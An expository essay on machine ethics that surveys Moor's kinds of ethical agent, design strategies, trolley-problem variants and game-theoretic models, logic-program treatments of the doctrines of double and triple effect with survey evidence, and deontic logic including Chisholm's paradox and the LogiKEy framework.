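# Machine Ethics: Artificial Agents That Reason About Morality, and the Problem of Modelling Collective Morality

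## What machine ethics is and what counts as a moral machine

Machine ethics is the field that tries to give machines the ability to make moral judgements and act on them. It differs from computer ethics, which studies what people do with their computers, such as a bank clerk using software to look up a neighbour's account. If a program has to decide by itself whether to give the neighbour's records to someone who asks, machine ethics is concerned with what the program should do and how anyone could build it to do that. In their 2011 edited collection *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson also distinguish ethics for machines from ethics for the people who use them.

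The practical case for machine ethics starts with unpredictability: the makers of large systems often cannot predict what those systems will do. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, point out that hundreds of engineers work on separate parts, and perhaps nobody fully grasps how the whole will respond to new inputs. Designers who can't foresee every situation can't write every response in advance, so they need a machine that can weigh its options itself. In the paper's example, a credit card company's computer flagged Colin Allen's account when he tried to buy fuel almost 2,000 miles from home, because it had no record of purchases leading there. A human had to remove the flag by telephone. This only delayed Allen, but a medical system that refused someone a life-saving operation on similar grounds would do much more harm.

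Some philosophers are interested in machine ethics mainly for what it reveals about moral theories. Anyone who tries to program a moral theory soon finds out where it is vague. Allen and colleagues go further and question whether a theory that nobody can turn into a program could ever have guided people.

Machine ethics aims to build what is usually called an artificial moral agent, a machine designed to take moral considerations into account when it makes decisions. The name implies more than many in the field want to claim. Allen and colleagues postpone the question of whether a machine could be genuinely ethical, and describe the engineering task as getting artificial agents to act as if they were moral agents. They disagreed about whether the right program could give a computer a mind. There is still no agreement on whether any such machine is a moral agent in the full sense.

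### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor gave the field its standard vocabulary for this dispute. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* begins with the ethical-impact agent, anything whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Even a digital watch is one if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, typically for safety or security. A cash machine checks the available funds, pays out the right amount and often limits a day's withdrawals, but it has no representation of honesty or theft.

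An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information about a variety of situations and works out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor's example is the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. They must not injure humans or let them come to harm, they must obey humans, and they must protect themselves. Each law gives way to the ones before it. Full ethical agents, of which normal adult humans are the main example, make ethical judgements too, but they also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something).

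The field mostly aims at explicit agents, as Moor advised. He considered full agents too high a target, at least for now, and implicit agents too low. An explicit agent would act from ethical principles, whereas a cash machine, which is an implicit agent, only acts in accordance with them. Asimov's robots show that a machine can have ethical principles without having good ones. Taken literally, their rule against letting humans come to harm might oblige a household robot to leave the house and roam the world preventing injuries.

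The border between implicit and explicit agents is less sharp than these examples suggest. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 systems, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) call a machine explicitly ethical when one can find moral premises directly in its programming or reasoning. Moor allows that a machine might acquire its ethical insight by training a neural network, a program that adjusts numerical weights until its answers fit its examples. Such a network might sort cases correctly without containing a moral premise that anyone can find. It could still be an explicit agent under Moor's description, but it is doubtful that it would be under the survey's. This matters more now than when Moor wrote, since most current AI systems are neural networks.

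The word "agent" is also disputed. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's weaker kinds are not agents at all. Tolmeijer and colleagues report a definition from the philosopher Kenneth Himma, on which a moral agent must be able to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and apply moral rules correctly in the paradigm cases. Himma thinks this requires consciousness. Tolmeijer and colleagues avoid the dispute by using "ethical machine" instead. Aijaz, in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, keeps the older term "artificial moral agent", restricts it in that paper to Moor's explicit kind, and grants that the moral agency of these machines is debatable. That usage seems sensible because it describes what the builders were trying to make without assuming they succeeded.

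### Ways of building one

*Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) named the main design strategies top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. A top-down design translates stated moral principles into a program. The programmer of a driverless train might write that the train must never steer towards a person, then add what it should do if there is a person on every track. In a bottom-up design, the machine isn't given principles but acquires them, or something that serves the same purpose, from labelled cases, from rewards for good behaviour, or from simulated evolution in which more successful variants leave more copies. A hybrid design combines the two approaches. For instance, a designer might fix a list of duties and let the machine learn from experts' verdicts which duty takes priority when two conflict.

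Top-down machines are more predictable than bottom-up ones because their behaviour follows from guidelines that people can read. However, human moral knowledge is rarely stated exactly enough for a program, so the programmer has to interpret it, and some of it may get lost. A bottom-up machine does not need this interpretation, but it can learn the wrong rule from its examples or fail on cases unlike any it has encountered.

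A top-down designer needs a theory to translate, and moral philosophy offers three main families:

- Consequentialists judge an act by its results. The right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.
- Deontologists judge an act by whether it fits certain rules or duties, such as the duty to keep a promise.
- Virtue ethicists look first at the agent's character, and call an act good if the agent shows virtues such as courage or honesty in doing it.

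Tolmeijer and colleagues illustrate the difference with a woman who helps an elderly man when teenagers harass him on the subway. Her action is right under all three families of theory. A consequentialist would approve because the pain and humiliation she spares him outweigh the teenagers' lost amusement, a deontologist because she fulfils the duty to help people in distress, and a virtue ethicist because she shows benevolence and courage.

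The three theories are not equally easy to program. Consequentialism resembles arithmetic, but Wallach notes in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* that the calculation would need extensive knowledge of the world, human psychology and the effects of actions. Rules seem easy to code until two of them conflict or the exceptions pile up. Virtue ethics has attracted few programmers, because it is hard to say what character a machine has, and because one cannot tell a virtuous act from a lucky one without knowing the reasons behind it. Builders of bottom-up systems still have to make moral choices, because somebody must label the training cases or set the rewards, and that person's moral views become part of the system.

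### The trolley and the donation game

Philosophers test moral theories on invented cases, and one of these appears throughout machine ethics. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined a runaway tram whose driver can only choose between two tracks. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone in its way. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the choice to a bystander in what is now the basic trolley case. The driver has fainted, the trolley is heading for the five, and the bystander can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one workman. Thomson thinks the bystander may throw the switch.

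The case is interesting because people judge a similar one differently. A surgeon has five patients who will die today without transplants, and a healthy young man with the right blood type has just come in for a check-up. He refuses to donate his organs. Everyone Thomson told this story to said that the surgeon may not operate, although here too one person would die and five would live. A program that only counts lives will throw the switch and will also kill the young man. A designer who wants the ordinary verdict in both cases has to find some difference between them that a machine can detect. The best-known candidate is the doctrine of double effect, named in Foot's title, which researchers have written out in logic.

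The trolley case involves one agent making one decision, but much of morality concerns what people do to and for each other. The standard example of this is the prisoner's dilemma. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, describes two vagabonds whom a sheriff questions in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet if both confess they serve longer terms than if both had kept quiet. Philipps credits the philosopher David Gauthier with noticing that contracts have the same structure when no state enforces them. Each party wants the deal to go through but fears being the only one to keep it.

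The donation game is the simplest version. Two players choose at the same moment, neither knowing what the other will do. A player who cooperates pays a cost c, and the other player receives a larger benefit b. A player who defects pays nothing and gives nothing. With b = 4 and c = 1, your own payoffs are these:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 | −1 |
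| **You defect** | 4 | 0 |

If both players cooperate, each gains 4 and loses 1, for a net gain of 3. If you defect against a cooperator, you keep all 4 and your partner loses 1.

Defection earns a higher payoff whatever the partner does. Against a cooperator it earns 4 instead of 3, and against a defector it earns 0 instead of −1. The difference is 1 in both cases, because defecting saves the cost c and your current choice doesn't affect what your partner sends you. Game theorists say that defection dominates cooperation. Two players who each reason correctly about their own payoffs therefore get 0 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had cooperated.

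In general, the four payoffs are ordered b > b − c > 0 > −c. Textbooks call them temptation, reward, penalty and sucker's payoff, and any game with payoffs in this order is a prisoner's dilemma. Philipps uses the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, which are those of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, with one point added to each. Not every prisoner's dilemma reduces to a donation game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting instead of cooperating gains a player 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so no single cost c fits.

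### From virtuous robots to two realms

Mitchell Waldrop used the phrase "machine ethics" in *AI Magazine* in 1987, but some of the earliest working models went by another name. In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson (1992) built programs to play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and found that his moral players did better than amoral competitors. The players met only once, so none could cooperate for the sake of future dealings. According to Philipps, they could cooperate because each program could recognise the other's strategy before moving.

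Gauthier had already proposed a conditional cooperator, which cooperates with anyone who will cooperate and defects against everyone else. Danielson thought this strategy passed up available gains. His reciprocal cooperator also exploits partners who cooperate unconditionally, and so earns 4 from them in the game above, where Gauthier's player earns 3. Gauthier replied that this was a moral monster. Danielson answered with an evolutionary argument. Conditional cooperators allow unconditional cooperators to survive, and plain egoists live by exploiting the unconditional cooperators, whereas a population of reciprocal cooperators would eliminate both. Philipps translated this into advice for human societies, that eliminating the careless would deprive profiteers of their income, and concluded that the attempt to deduce morality from rationality had failed. The objection is fair, because a strategy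 can win a tournament without deserving admiration.

Other philosophers were more interested in individual machines. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent". As Allen and colleagues later described it, the three considered a moral version of the Turing test, in which a judge reads about the actions of a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. They also saw that matching humans might be too low a standard. A symposium followed in 2005, and Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson were among the editors of its report. Moor published his four kinds in 2006. The Andersons argued in these years that an ethical machine should be able to justify a decision by citing the principle behind it. Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* came out in 2009.

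The computer scientists Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya then named the two lines of work the individual realm and the collective realm in *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics*. Their book *Programming Machine Ethics* (2016) follows the same division. Work in the individual realm, which includes the trolley case, models the knowledge and moral reasoning of one agent. Pereira and Saptawijaya do this with logic programs. Work in the collective realm studies how norms arise in a population, using evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of how strategies spread when players copy the successful ones more often. These players are mostly simple-minded and pick from a fixed set of actions, often in some form of the prisoner's dilemma. Pereira and Saptawijaya regard the two realms as intertwined, since thinking individuals make up the populations, and they want to give the simple players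 some of the reasoning that the logic programs model.

The collective realm is arguably the older of the two. Early AI concentrated on single agents, as an encyclopedia entry that shares Danielson's title observes, whereas artificial morality began with many. Yet not everyone would count it as machine ethics. Tolmeijer and colleagues excluded from their survey simulations that only look at how ethics emerges among artificial agents. The exclusion is understandable, because cooperation may spread through a population in which no player judges anything right or wrong. It is unclear whether such a model can capture the morality of a group or can only show when cooperation benefits the players.

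The individual realm has a different problem. A logic program can return the verdict that most people give on the trolley case and print the principle it applied, but it is unclear whether a machine that reasons correctly in this way understands its conclusions.

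## When harm is permissible: the doctrine of double effect in logic

The doctrine of double effect is the usual explanation of why the bystander may throw the switch but the surgeon may not operate. It holds that a harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect of achieving a greater good, but not as the means to that good. The workman's death is a side effect, since the five on the main track would be just as safe if the side track were empty. But the surgeon's five patients need the young man's organs, so killing him is the means of saving them.

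The doctrine goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. Modern versions spell out several conditions. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, list four for an act with both a good and a bad effect:

- The act itself is morally good or indifferent.
- The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
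- The agent intends only the good effect.
- The good effect is at least as great as the bad one.

The Footbridge case is the standard example of an act that violates the doctrine. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone shoves a heavy man off a bridge into its path, where his body will stop it. The shove meets the first condition because Berreby and colleagues judge the act of pushing separately from its circumstances. It fails the second and third, even though four more people would live.

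Thomson's Loop case is harder. The side track bends back towards the five, and a heavy man is sitting on it. If the trolley turns, it will hit him and stop. Without him, it would come round and kill the five. Hitting him is therefore a means of saving them, so the doctrine forbids turning the trolley. Pereira and Saptawijaya write in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality* that most moral philosophers nonetheless think turning it is permissible.

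The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to account for this. It distinguishes acting in order to bring about an effect from acting because the effect will occur, and it forbids only the first when the effect is a harm. In Kamm's example, a host gives a party in order to have fun with her friends, but she would not give it if she had to clean up alone. She goes ahead because she expects her guests to feel indebted and help, but she isn't giving the party in order to make them feel indebted. Likewise, someone in the Loop case can turn the trolley in order to get it away from the five, and do so because it will hit the man, without aiming to hit him.

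### Forbidden outcomes as constraints

Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote both doctrines as logic programs. A logic program is a list of rules, each giving a conclusion and the conditions sufficient for it. In abduction, the program starts from a goal and searches for assumptions that would achieve it. In a trolley case, the available assumptions, called abducibles, are the agent's possible actions, such as throwing the switch or shoving the man.

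Some of the solutions will be wrong, so the program also contains integrity constraints, which are rules whose conclusion is a contradiction, such as "false ← intentional killing". If a set of assumptions makes intentional killing true, the program discards it. A preference rule then compares the remaining options, typically by how many people die. Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *Logic Programming Applied to Machine Ethics*, describe the constraints as capturing deontological judgement and the preferences as capturing utilitarian judgement (a form of consequentialism). In the basic trolley case, throwing the switch and doing nothing both satisfy the constraint, and the program prefers throwing the switch because fewer people die. In Footbridge, the constraint rules out the shove before the program compares deaths, however many lives the shove would save.

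This gives the right answers, but only if the intentional killings are labelled, and in the early programs the programmer labelled them. The Footbridge program had a rule that labelled the man's death an intentional killing, and the program for the basic case had a rule that labelled the workman's death unintentional. Berreby and colleagues object that the programmer simply writes in whether the outcome fits the doctrine, and that each new case needs its own program. The objection seems right, because the difficult part of applying double effect is working out whether a harm is a means or a side effect, and a person had already done that. Pereira and Saptawijaya themselves acknowledge that a constraint on impermissible acts works only if someone has described the case in enough detail for it to apply.

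### Asking what would have happened

Their later method works out from the causal rules whether a harm is a means. It uses counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if something had been different. If the goal would not have been achieved had the harm not occurred, the harm was a means to it, and the act is impermissible under the doctrine of double effect. Otherwise, the harm was a side effect.

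A program can't evaluate a counterfactual just by reading its rules as "if ... then" sentences. In ordinary logic a conditional with a false first part is automatically true, and the first part of a counterfactual is false by design. Pereira and Saptawijaya therefore adapt a three-step procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, leaving out its probabilities. They use the example of a forest fire and ask whether the forest would have burned without the lightning.

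1. The program abduces the background. It looks for assumptions that explain what happened, and settles on a storm and no barbecue.
2. It intervenes. It switches the lightning off, overriding the rule that storms bring lightning, and leaves everything else in place, including the storm itself.
3. It checks the result. It works out what now follows from the rules, and finds no fire. The counterfactual is valid, which is the authors' word for one that passes the procedure.

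If there had been a barbecue as well as a storm, the forest would have burned even without the lightning, so the counterfactual would not be valid. QUALM, the prototype that runs the procedure, can undo the intervention afterwards and return to the facts.

Two bombing cases show how this applies to double effect. A terror bomber kills civilians to frighten the enemy into ending the war. In the program's rules, the bombing causes the deaths, the deaths cause terror, and the terror ends the war. If the program blocks the deaths, the war goes on, so the deaths are a means and the bombing is impermissible. A tactical bomber destroys a military target and kills the same number of civilians nearby. Destroying the target ends the war even when the program blocks the deaths, so the deaths are a side effect and the bombing is permissible.

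### Loop and Loop-Push

With the abbreviations written out, the program for the Loop case has three rules and one fact:

```
five_saved ← man_hit
man_hit ← trolley_on_side_track, man_on_side_track
trolley_on_side_track ← divert
man_on_side_track
```

To apply double effect, the program tests whether the five would have died if the trolley had not hit the man. It first uses abduction to explain the facts, assuming the only abducible, "divert", which means that the agent diverted the trolley. It then intervenes to block the hit, leaving the trolley and the man on the side track. No other rule leads to the five being saved, so they die. The counterfactual is therefore valid, and double effect forbids diverting the trolley.

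For triple effect, Pereira and Saptawijaya add two counterfactuals. The first is that the trolley would not have hit the man if he had not been on the side track, which is valid because his presence is one of the two conditions for the hit. The second is that the trolley would not have hit him if nobody had pushed him there, which is not valid because nobody did push him. The program lists his presence as a plain fact and contains no pushing action to explain it. They conclude that the harm required no deliberate act of putting him in the way, and that triple effect permits diverting the trolley.

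In the Loop-Push case, the side track starts out empty. The agent diverts the trolley and pushes a heavy man onto the side track to stop it. The only changes to the program are that the rule "man_on_side_track ← push" replaces the fact that a man is on the side track, and "push" becomes a second abducible. The program must now assume both actions to explain why the trolley hits the man. As before, the five people die if the hit is blocked, but blocking the push now prevents the hit.

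| | Loop | Loop-Push |
|---|---|---|
| If the trolley had not hit the man, the five would have died | valid | valid |
| If nobody had pushed the man, the trolley would not have hit him | not valid | valid |
| Double effect | impermissible | impermissible |
| Triple effect | permissible | impermissible |

The literature assigns these verdicts to the two doctrines, and Pereira and Saptawijaya say they want only to show that their method can express them, not to defend either doctrine. But their test for triple effect is not quite Kamm's. Kamm's distinction concerns the agent's reasons, whereas the program checks whether the agent did something extra to put the victim in harm's way. It therefore permits a man to divert the trolley in order to kill an old enemy on the loop. The test also seems to permit terror bombing, because the civilians already live in the city and nobody has to put them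 there, just as nobody has to put the man on the loop. Yet the terror bomber drops the bombs in order to kill them, which triple effect forbids.

The counterfactual for double effect has a different weakness, which Berreby and colleagues illustrate with a well-known puzzle about causation. Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, which Billy would have shattered with his own rock if she hadn't. Suzy's throw still caused the bottle to break. Suppose, similarly, that killing civilians ends a war which a blockade would have ended anyway. Because the war would have ended without the killings, the program treats them as a side effect. Pereira and Saptawijaya handle a related case, in which two allied countries both bomb civilians, by treating the allies as a single agent and asking what would have happened if neither had killed anyone. This doesn't help with the blockade, which isn't a killing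 and so would still have ended the war.

Berreby and colleagues avoid the problem by tracing the chain of events that actually took place. One part of their program states what each event requires and what it changes, without using moral terms. A separate part forbids any act whose bad consequence brings about a good event or prevents a bad one, with matching rules for acts that prevent good events. If the agent pushes the man off the bridge, the train's crash into him prevents its crash into the five, so the push is impermissible. Throwing the switch prevents the crash into the five directly. A single program models both options and selects the switch, without any labels for intentional killing. If the programmer swaps the numbers of people on the two tracks, throwing the switch becomes impermissible too. However, Berreby and colleagues equate using a harm as a means with intending it, so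 their program cannot draw Kamm's distinction. They leave triple effect for later work on intention.

### Do people judge this way?

Pereira and Saptawijaya compare their verdicts with the results of a survey by Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), published in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*. About 5,000 English speakers from 120 countries took the test online between September 2003 and January 2004. Each person read three dilemmas and one control scenario, from a pool of 19, and said whether the act was permissible. The analysis covered four of the dilemmas. It used only the first scenario each person saw, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and therefore compared different groups of people. It excluded the 2.7% who accepted a death in the control scenario when there was an alternative that harmed no one.

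The scenarios came in two pairs. In the first, Denise can turn a train onto a side track, and Frank can shove a heavy man off a footbridge. In the second, Ned and Oscar can each send a train round a loop. Ned's loop has a man on it who is heavy enough to slow the train, while Oscar's has a heavy object that will slow it and a man standing in front of the object.

| | Share who said permissible | Double effect | Triple effect |
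|---|---|---|---|
| Denise (side track) | 89% | permissible | permissible |
| Frank (footbridge) | 11% | impermissible | impermissible |
| Ned (man stops train) | 56% | impermissible | permissible |
| Oscar (object stops train) | 72% | permissible | permissible |

The large gap between Denise and Frank is weak evidence for double effect, because Frank also touches his victim and creates a new threat, whereas Denise redirects an existing one. Ned and Oscar are a better comparison because both throw a switch, and the main difference is whether the man's body stops the train. The 16-point gap between them is statistically significant but much smaller than the gap between Denise and Frank.

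Pereira and Saptawijaya cite the 56% who judged Ned's act permissible as support for triple effect. Triple effect matches that majority verdict, but it also permits Oscar's act, so it can't explain why fewer people accepted Ned's. Double effect explains why fewer did, but it forbids Ned's act, which most people accepted. For many people, using someone as a means probably counts against an act without settling whether it is permissible. A program that can only output "permissible" or "impermissible" can't represent that.

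Hauser and colleagues found much the same pattern across ages, sexes, religions and levels of education, within the limits of their sample. When asked to justify their answers, most participants failed to give a reason that could account for them. The researchers suggest that people may apply double effect without being aware of it. If so, a logic program that outputs the principle behind its verdict provides a justification that most of the people whose judgments it models could not give.

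A later and much larger survey, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), asked what a man in each situation should do. On average across countries, 81% chose the sacrifice in the basic case, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, and the order was the same in every country. The participants were volunteers, and about a third were young, college-educated men. The consistent order supports the idea that people everywhere are sensitive to something like the difference between means and side effects. But the Footbridge result is a problem for anyone who wants to build double effect into a machine on the grounds that it matches common opinion, because about half of the participants endorsed shoving the man.

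### Conditions on intention

None of the programs so far contains anything that stands for an agent's intention. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, think that any proper version of the doctrine needs it. They use a logic called the deontic cognitive event calculus. It has rules for how events start and end states of affairs, together with operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do at a given time. An action complies with the doctrine if it meets four formal conditions:

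- **F1.** The action is not forbidden in itself.
- **F2.** Its net utility is greater than a set threshold γ. To calculate this, one adds up the utilities of the states the action starts, subtracts the utilities of the states it ends, and sums over every moment up to some time horizon H.
- **F3.** The agent intends at least one good effect, and one cannot prove that it intends any bad effect.
- **F4.** No bad effect is a means to a good effect.

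They also state a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not be in a situation where it has to act this way. They left it informal because it requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different. No earlier formal treatment had included such a condition. The condition arguably concerns the agent's attitude more than the act, since a bystander who throws the switch but is secretly pleased to have an excuse would fail it.

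F4 needs a definition of "means", and the one used here differs from the counterfactual one. The test is to delete every statement that mentions any person or thing involved in the harm. If it then follows that a later good does not happen, the harm was a means to that good. In the basic trolley case, deleting the man on the side track makes no difference to the people on the main track, but in Footbridge, deleting the heavy man leaves nothing to stop the trolley.

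Deleting objects is a crude way to test whether an action is a means to an effect, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's own examples show. If someone throws a stone at a window, deleting the stone leaves the window whole, so the test correctly counts the throw as a means of breaking it. If someone hits the window with a bat instead, the window is involved in the hitting, so the test deletes it along with the bat, leaving no window to break. The test still gives the right answer, but it would have given the same answer if the bat had played no part. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that the example is unintuitive and call their definition "far from perfect".

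The flaw can also produce wrong verdicts. Suppose a drug cures a patient but makes her sick for a day before the cure takes effect. Her sickness is a side effect. But because the sickness involves her, the test deletes the patient, which leaves nobody to cure. The test therefore seems to count the sickness as a means, and F4 forbids the drug. Pereira and Saptawijaya's procedure avoids this error because it blocks the sickness without deleting the patient, and she still recovers.

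Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested their conditions on simplified versions of the basic case and Footbridge, with two people in danger instead of five. Each death had a utility of −1, and γ was 0.5. The agent believed that it ought to save the two, so the logic inferred that the agent intended to save them. Throwing the switch met all four conditions, and pushing the man failed only F4.

That result is a problem for their treatment of triple effect, which they describe as allowing harm as a means as long as the agent does not explicitly intend the harm. An agent following this version could then ignore F4. The push met every other condition, so it would be permitted. Pereira and Saptawijaya's version forbids pushing a man into the trolley's path, and any version faithful to Kamm should surely forbid it too.

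### Can a logic program handle belief and intention?

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord object more generally to using logic programs for this work. Such programs are extensional, meaning that replacing one name with another for the same thing never makes a true statement false. This works for sentences like "the killer is tall", but not for sentences about what someone knows or intends. Suppose a detective knows that the killer is the owner of the knife. Moe owns the knife, but the detective doesn't know that Moe is the killer. If "knows" works like any other predicate, the program can replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and derive that the detective does know it, which produces a contradiction from three statements that could all be true together.

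Their own theorem prover avoids this by replacing each statement about belief or intention with a single unanalysed symbol before applying ordinary logic, so that it cannot swap names inside the statement. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, give a case that needs even finer distinctions. Double effect seems to forbid a soldier from saving her comrades by throwing herself on a grenade, because she uses her own injury as a means. They revise the doctrine to allow harm as a means if the agent knows that it alone will be harmed. The soldier has to know that *she* will suffer. Knowing that the person nearest the grenade will suffer isn't enough, because she might not realise that she is that person.

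The knife argument shows what goes wrong if a program treats "knows" as an ordinary predicate, but defenders of logic programs can reply that Pereira and Saptawijaya's trolley programs contain no such predicate. These programs evaluate each case from the point of view of the agent who acts, take the agent's goal as given, and check whether the harm is necessary to achieve it. Defenders can also point to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's own simulations, where the two scenarios differed only in F4, which concerns causes. The intention operator therefore did not help to separate the permissible act from the impermissible one.

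Logic programs can take some account of intention. Saptawijaya and Pereira describe a program for a jury that must decide whether a defendant shoved a man off a footbridge on purpose. Nobody saw the shove, so the program estimates the probability that it was intentional from whether the defendant was running and whether the bridge was slippery. It returns a guilty verdict only if that probability is at least 0.95. In *Towards Modeling Morality Computationally with Logic Programming*, they also planned to add methods for recognising intentions. Estimating the probability that someone acted on purpose still falls far short of a logic of intention. It doesn't let a program reason about what one agent believes another intends, so it can't handle the soldier's case.

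Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's best argument for representing intention directly is about two self-driving cars. Each has to hit either a person or a dog, and each hits the dog. The cars have the same options and utilities, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. On their account, that car violates double effect by hitting the dog, while the other complies with it. An inspector who could see only the cars' behaviour and utilities could not tell them apart, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord require any system under test to reveal its intentions and prohibitions. They regard a complete black box as impossible to verify.

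### Scanlon's objection and rules with exceptions

It is not obvious that the two cars deserve different verdicts. Hitting the dog was right in both cases, and the second car's fault was that it sought a justification for doing so. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon makes this kind of objection to double effect as a whole. He distinguishes between the deliberative use of moral principles, to decide whether an act is permissible, and their critical use, to assess how an agent decided what to do. Scanlon thinks double effect appeals to us because we confuse the two. We notice something wrong with the reasoning of an agent who aims at a death, and mistake it for what makes the act impermissible.

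Scanlon explains why terror bombing is wrong without appealing to the bomber's intention. He argues that the general prohibition on killing has an exception in war for attacks that bring a military advantage, such as destroying weapons, and that frightening the population does not qualify. On this view, moral dilemmas are about which exceptions a principle has and when they apply. Under contractualism, Scanlon's wider theory, the principles that count are those that nobody could reasonably reject.

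Logic programming is well suited to principles with exceptions. Pereira and Saptawijaya model these principles with defeasible rules, which hold unless something overrides them. For example, a rule might make killing impermissible unless the program can show that an exception applies. New information or a new rule can then reverse a verdict without changing the original principle. This approach also removes much of the need to represent intention, since the program evaluates acts.

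Saptawijaya and Pereira demonstrate the approach with a story about a robot that must rescue a princess. To reach her, it must fight either a giant spider or a human ninja. The robot starts with a rule that it should fight only if its chance of survival is above 0.6. Its chance is 0.7 against the ninja and 0.4 against the spider, so it fights the ninja. When the story restarts, the princess imposes a rule against killing humans. The robot now has no acceptable opponent and abandons the rescue. She then adds a rule that a knight must save her whatever the risk, so the robot fights the spider and dies.

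Saptawijaya and Pereira present this as a form of Scanlon's deliberative use of principles. It resembles Scanlon's account in that one consideration defeats another, but it lacks what makes his theory a moral one. The robot can point out that two rules conflict, but it cannot argue that it could reasonably reject a rule requiring it to die. The princess's rules take effect simply because she imposes them. Pereira and Saptawijaya suggest that formal models of argument could settle whether an exception is justified, but someone would still have to tell the program what counts as a reasonable objection.

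## Duty: deontic logic and Kant's universal law

A rule such as the princess's ban on killing humans states a duty. Deontic logic studies what follows from duties. Its basic operator is O, where O(p) means that p is obligatory, and it defines two other operators in terms of O. Something is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory, so F(p) means O(not p). Something is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory, so P(p) means not O(not p).

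Standard deontic logic has two main axioms. The first is that if p is obligatory, and it is obligatory that p implies q, then q is obligatory. The second is that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, or equivalently, that whatever is obligatory is permitted. Logicians usually interpret "p is obligatory" to mean that p is true in every acceptable possible world.

### Duties for people who break duties

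This logic breaks down as soon as someone violates a duty. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with four sentences about a man named Jones:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

All four could easily be true together. But in standard deontic logic, sentences 1 and 2 imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours, while 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to. That contradicts the axiom against conflicting duties. In ordinary logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so a program with the four sentences as premises could derive any duty.

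Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies because somebody has broken, or will break, another duty. Duties to apologise, repair damage or pay a fine are of this kind, and a machine that works among people needs them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains why the simple fixes fail. Dropping the axiom against conflicts still leaves Jones with conflicting duties, and in any logic of this family a single conflict makes everything obligatory. Rewording sentence 3 as "it ought to be that if Jones does not go, he does not tell them" removes the contradiction, but the new sentence follows from sentence 1, so it adds nothing.

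A better repair is to make obligation conditional. Dyadic deontic logic has an operator O(q/p), which means q is obligatory given p. In Lennart Åqvist's version, system E, possible worlds are ranked from better to worse, and O(q/p) is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. Suppose the best worlds are those where Jones goes and tells his neighbours, and the next best are those where he stays at home and says nothing. Then, without contradiction, he ought to go, he ought to tell them given that he goes, and he ought to keep quiet given that he stays.

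However, system E is a poor guide for Jones once he is sitting at home. In the best worlds overall he goes and tells his neighbours, so he still has an unconditional duty to tell them. The system cannot derive a plain duty to keep quiet from "he is not going" and "given that he is not going, he ought to keep quiet". The logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones therefore distinguish ideal from actual obligations. An actual obligation arises when its condition is settled and the agent can still either comply or not. Once Chisholm's Jones has decided to stay, he ideally ought to go and tell his neighbours, but he actually ought to keep quiet.

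The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that the two kinds of obligation can't both guide action because nobody could comply with both. If only actual obligations guide action, Jones strangely escapes his duty to go by deciding to break it. Once he has settled on staying, going no longer counts as an open option for him, so he has no actual obligation to go, although under the logic he has still violated an ideal obligation.

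### Swapping logics by machine

No deontic logic is generally accepted, so it helps to be able to try several on the same problem. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework for doing this. It has three layers: a logic, a moral or legal theory written in that logic, and an application. If a test of one layer fails, the user can change another.

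LogiKEy translates each deontic logic into higher-order logic, a language expressive enough to describe the possible worlds and their ranking directly. Existing software for higher-order logic can then do the reasoning. The main tool is Isabelle/HOL, a program that helps people construct proofs and checks every step. A companion tool, Nitpick, looks for a situation in which a set of statements would all be true. Encoding System E takes only about 30 lines of code.

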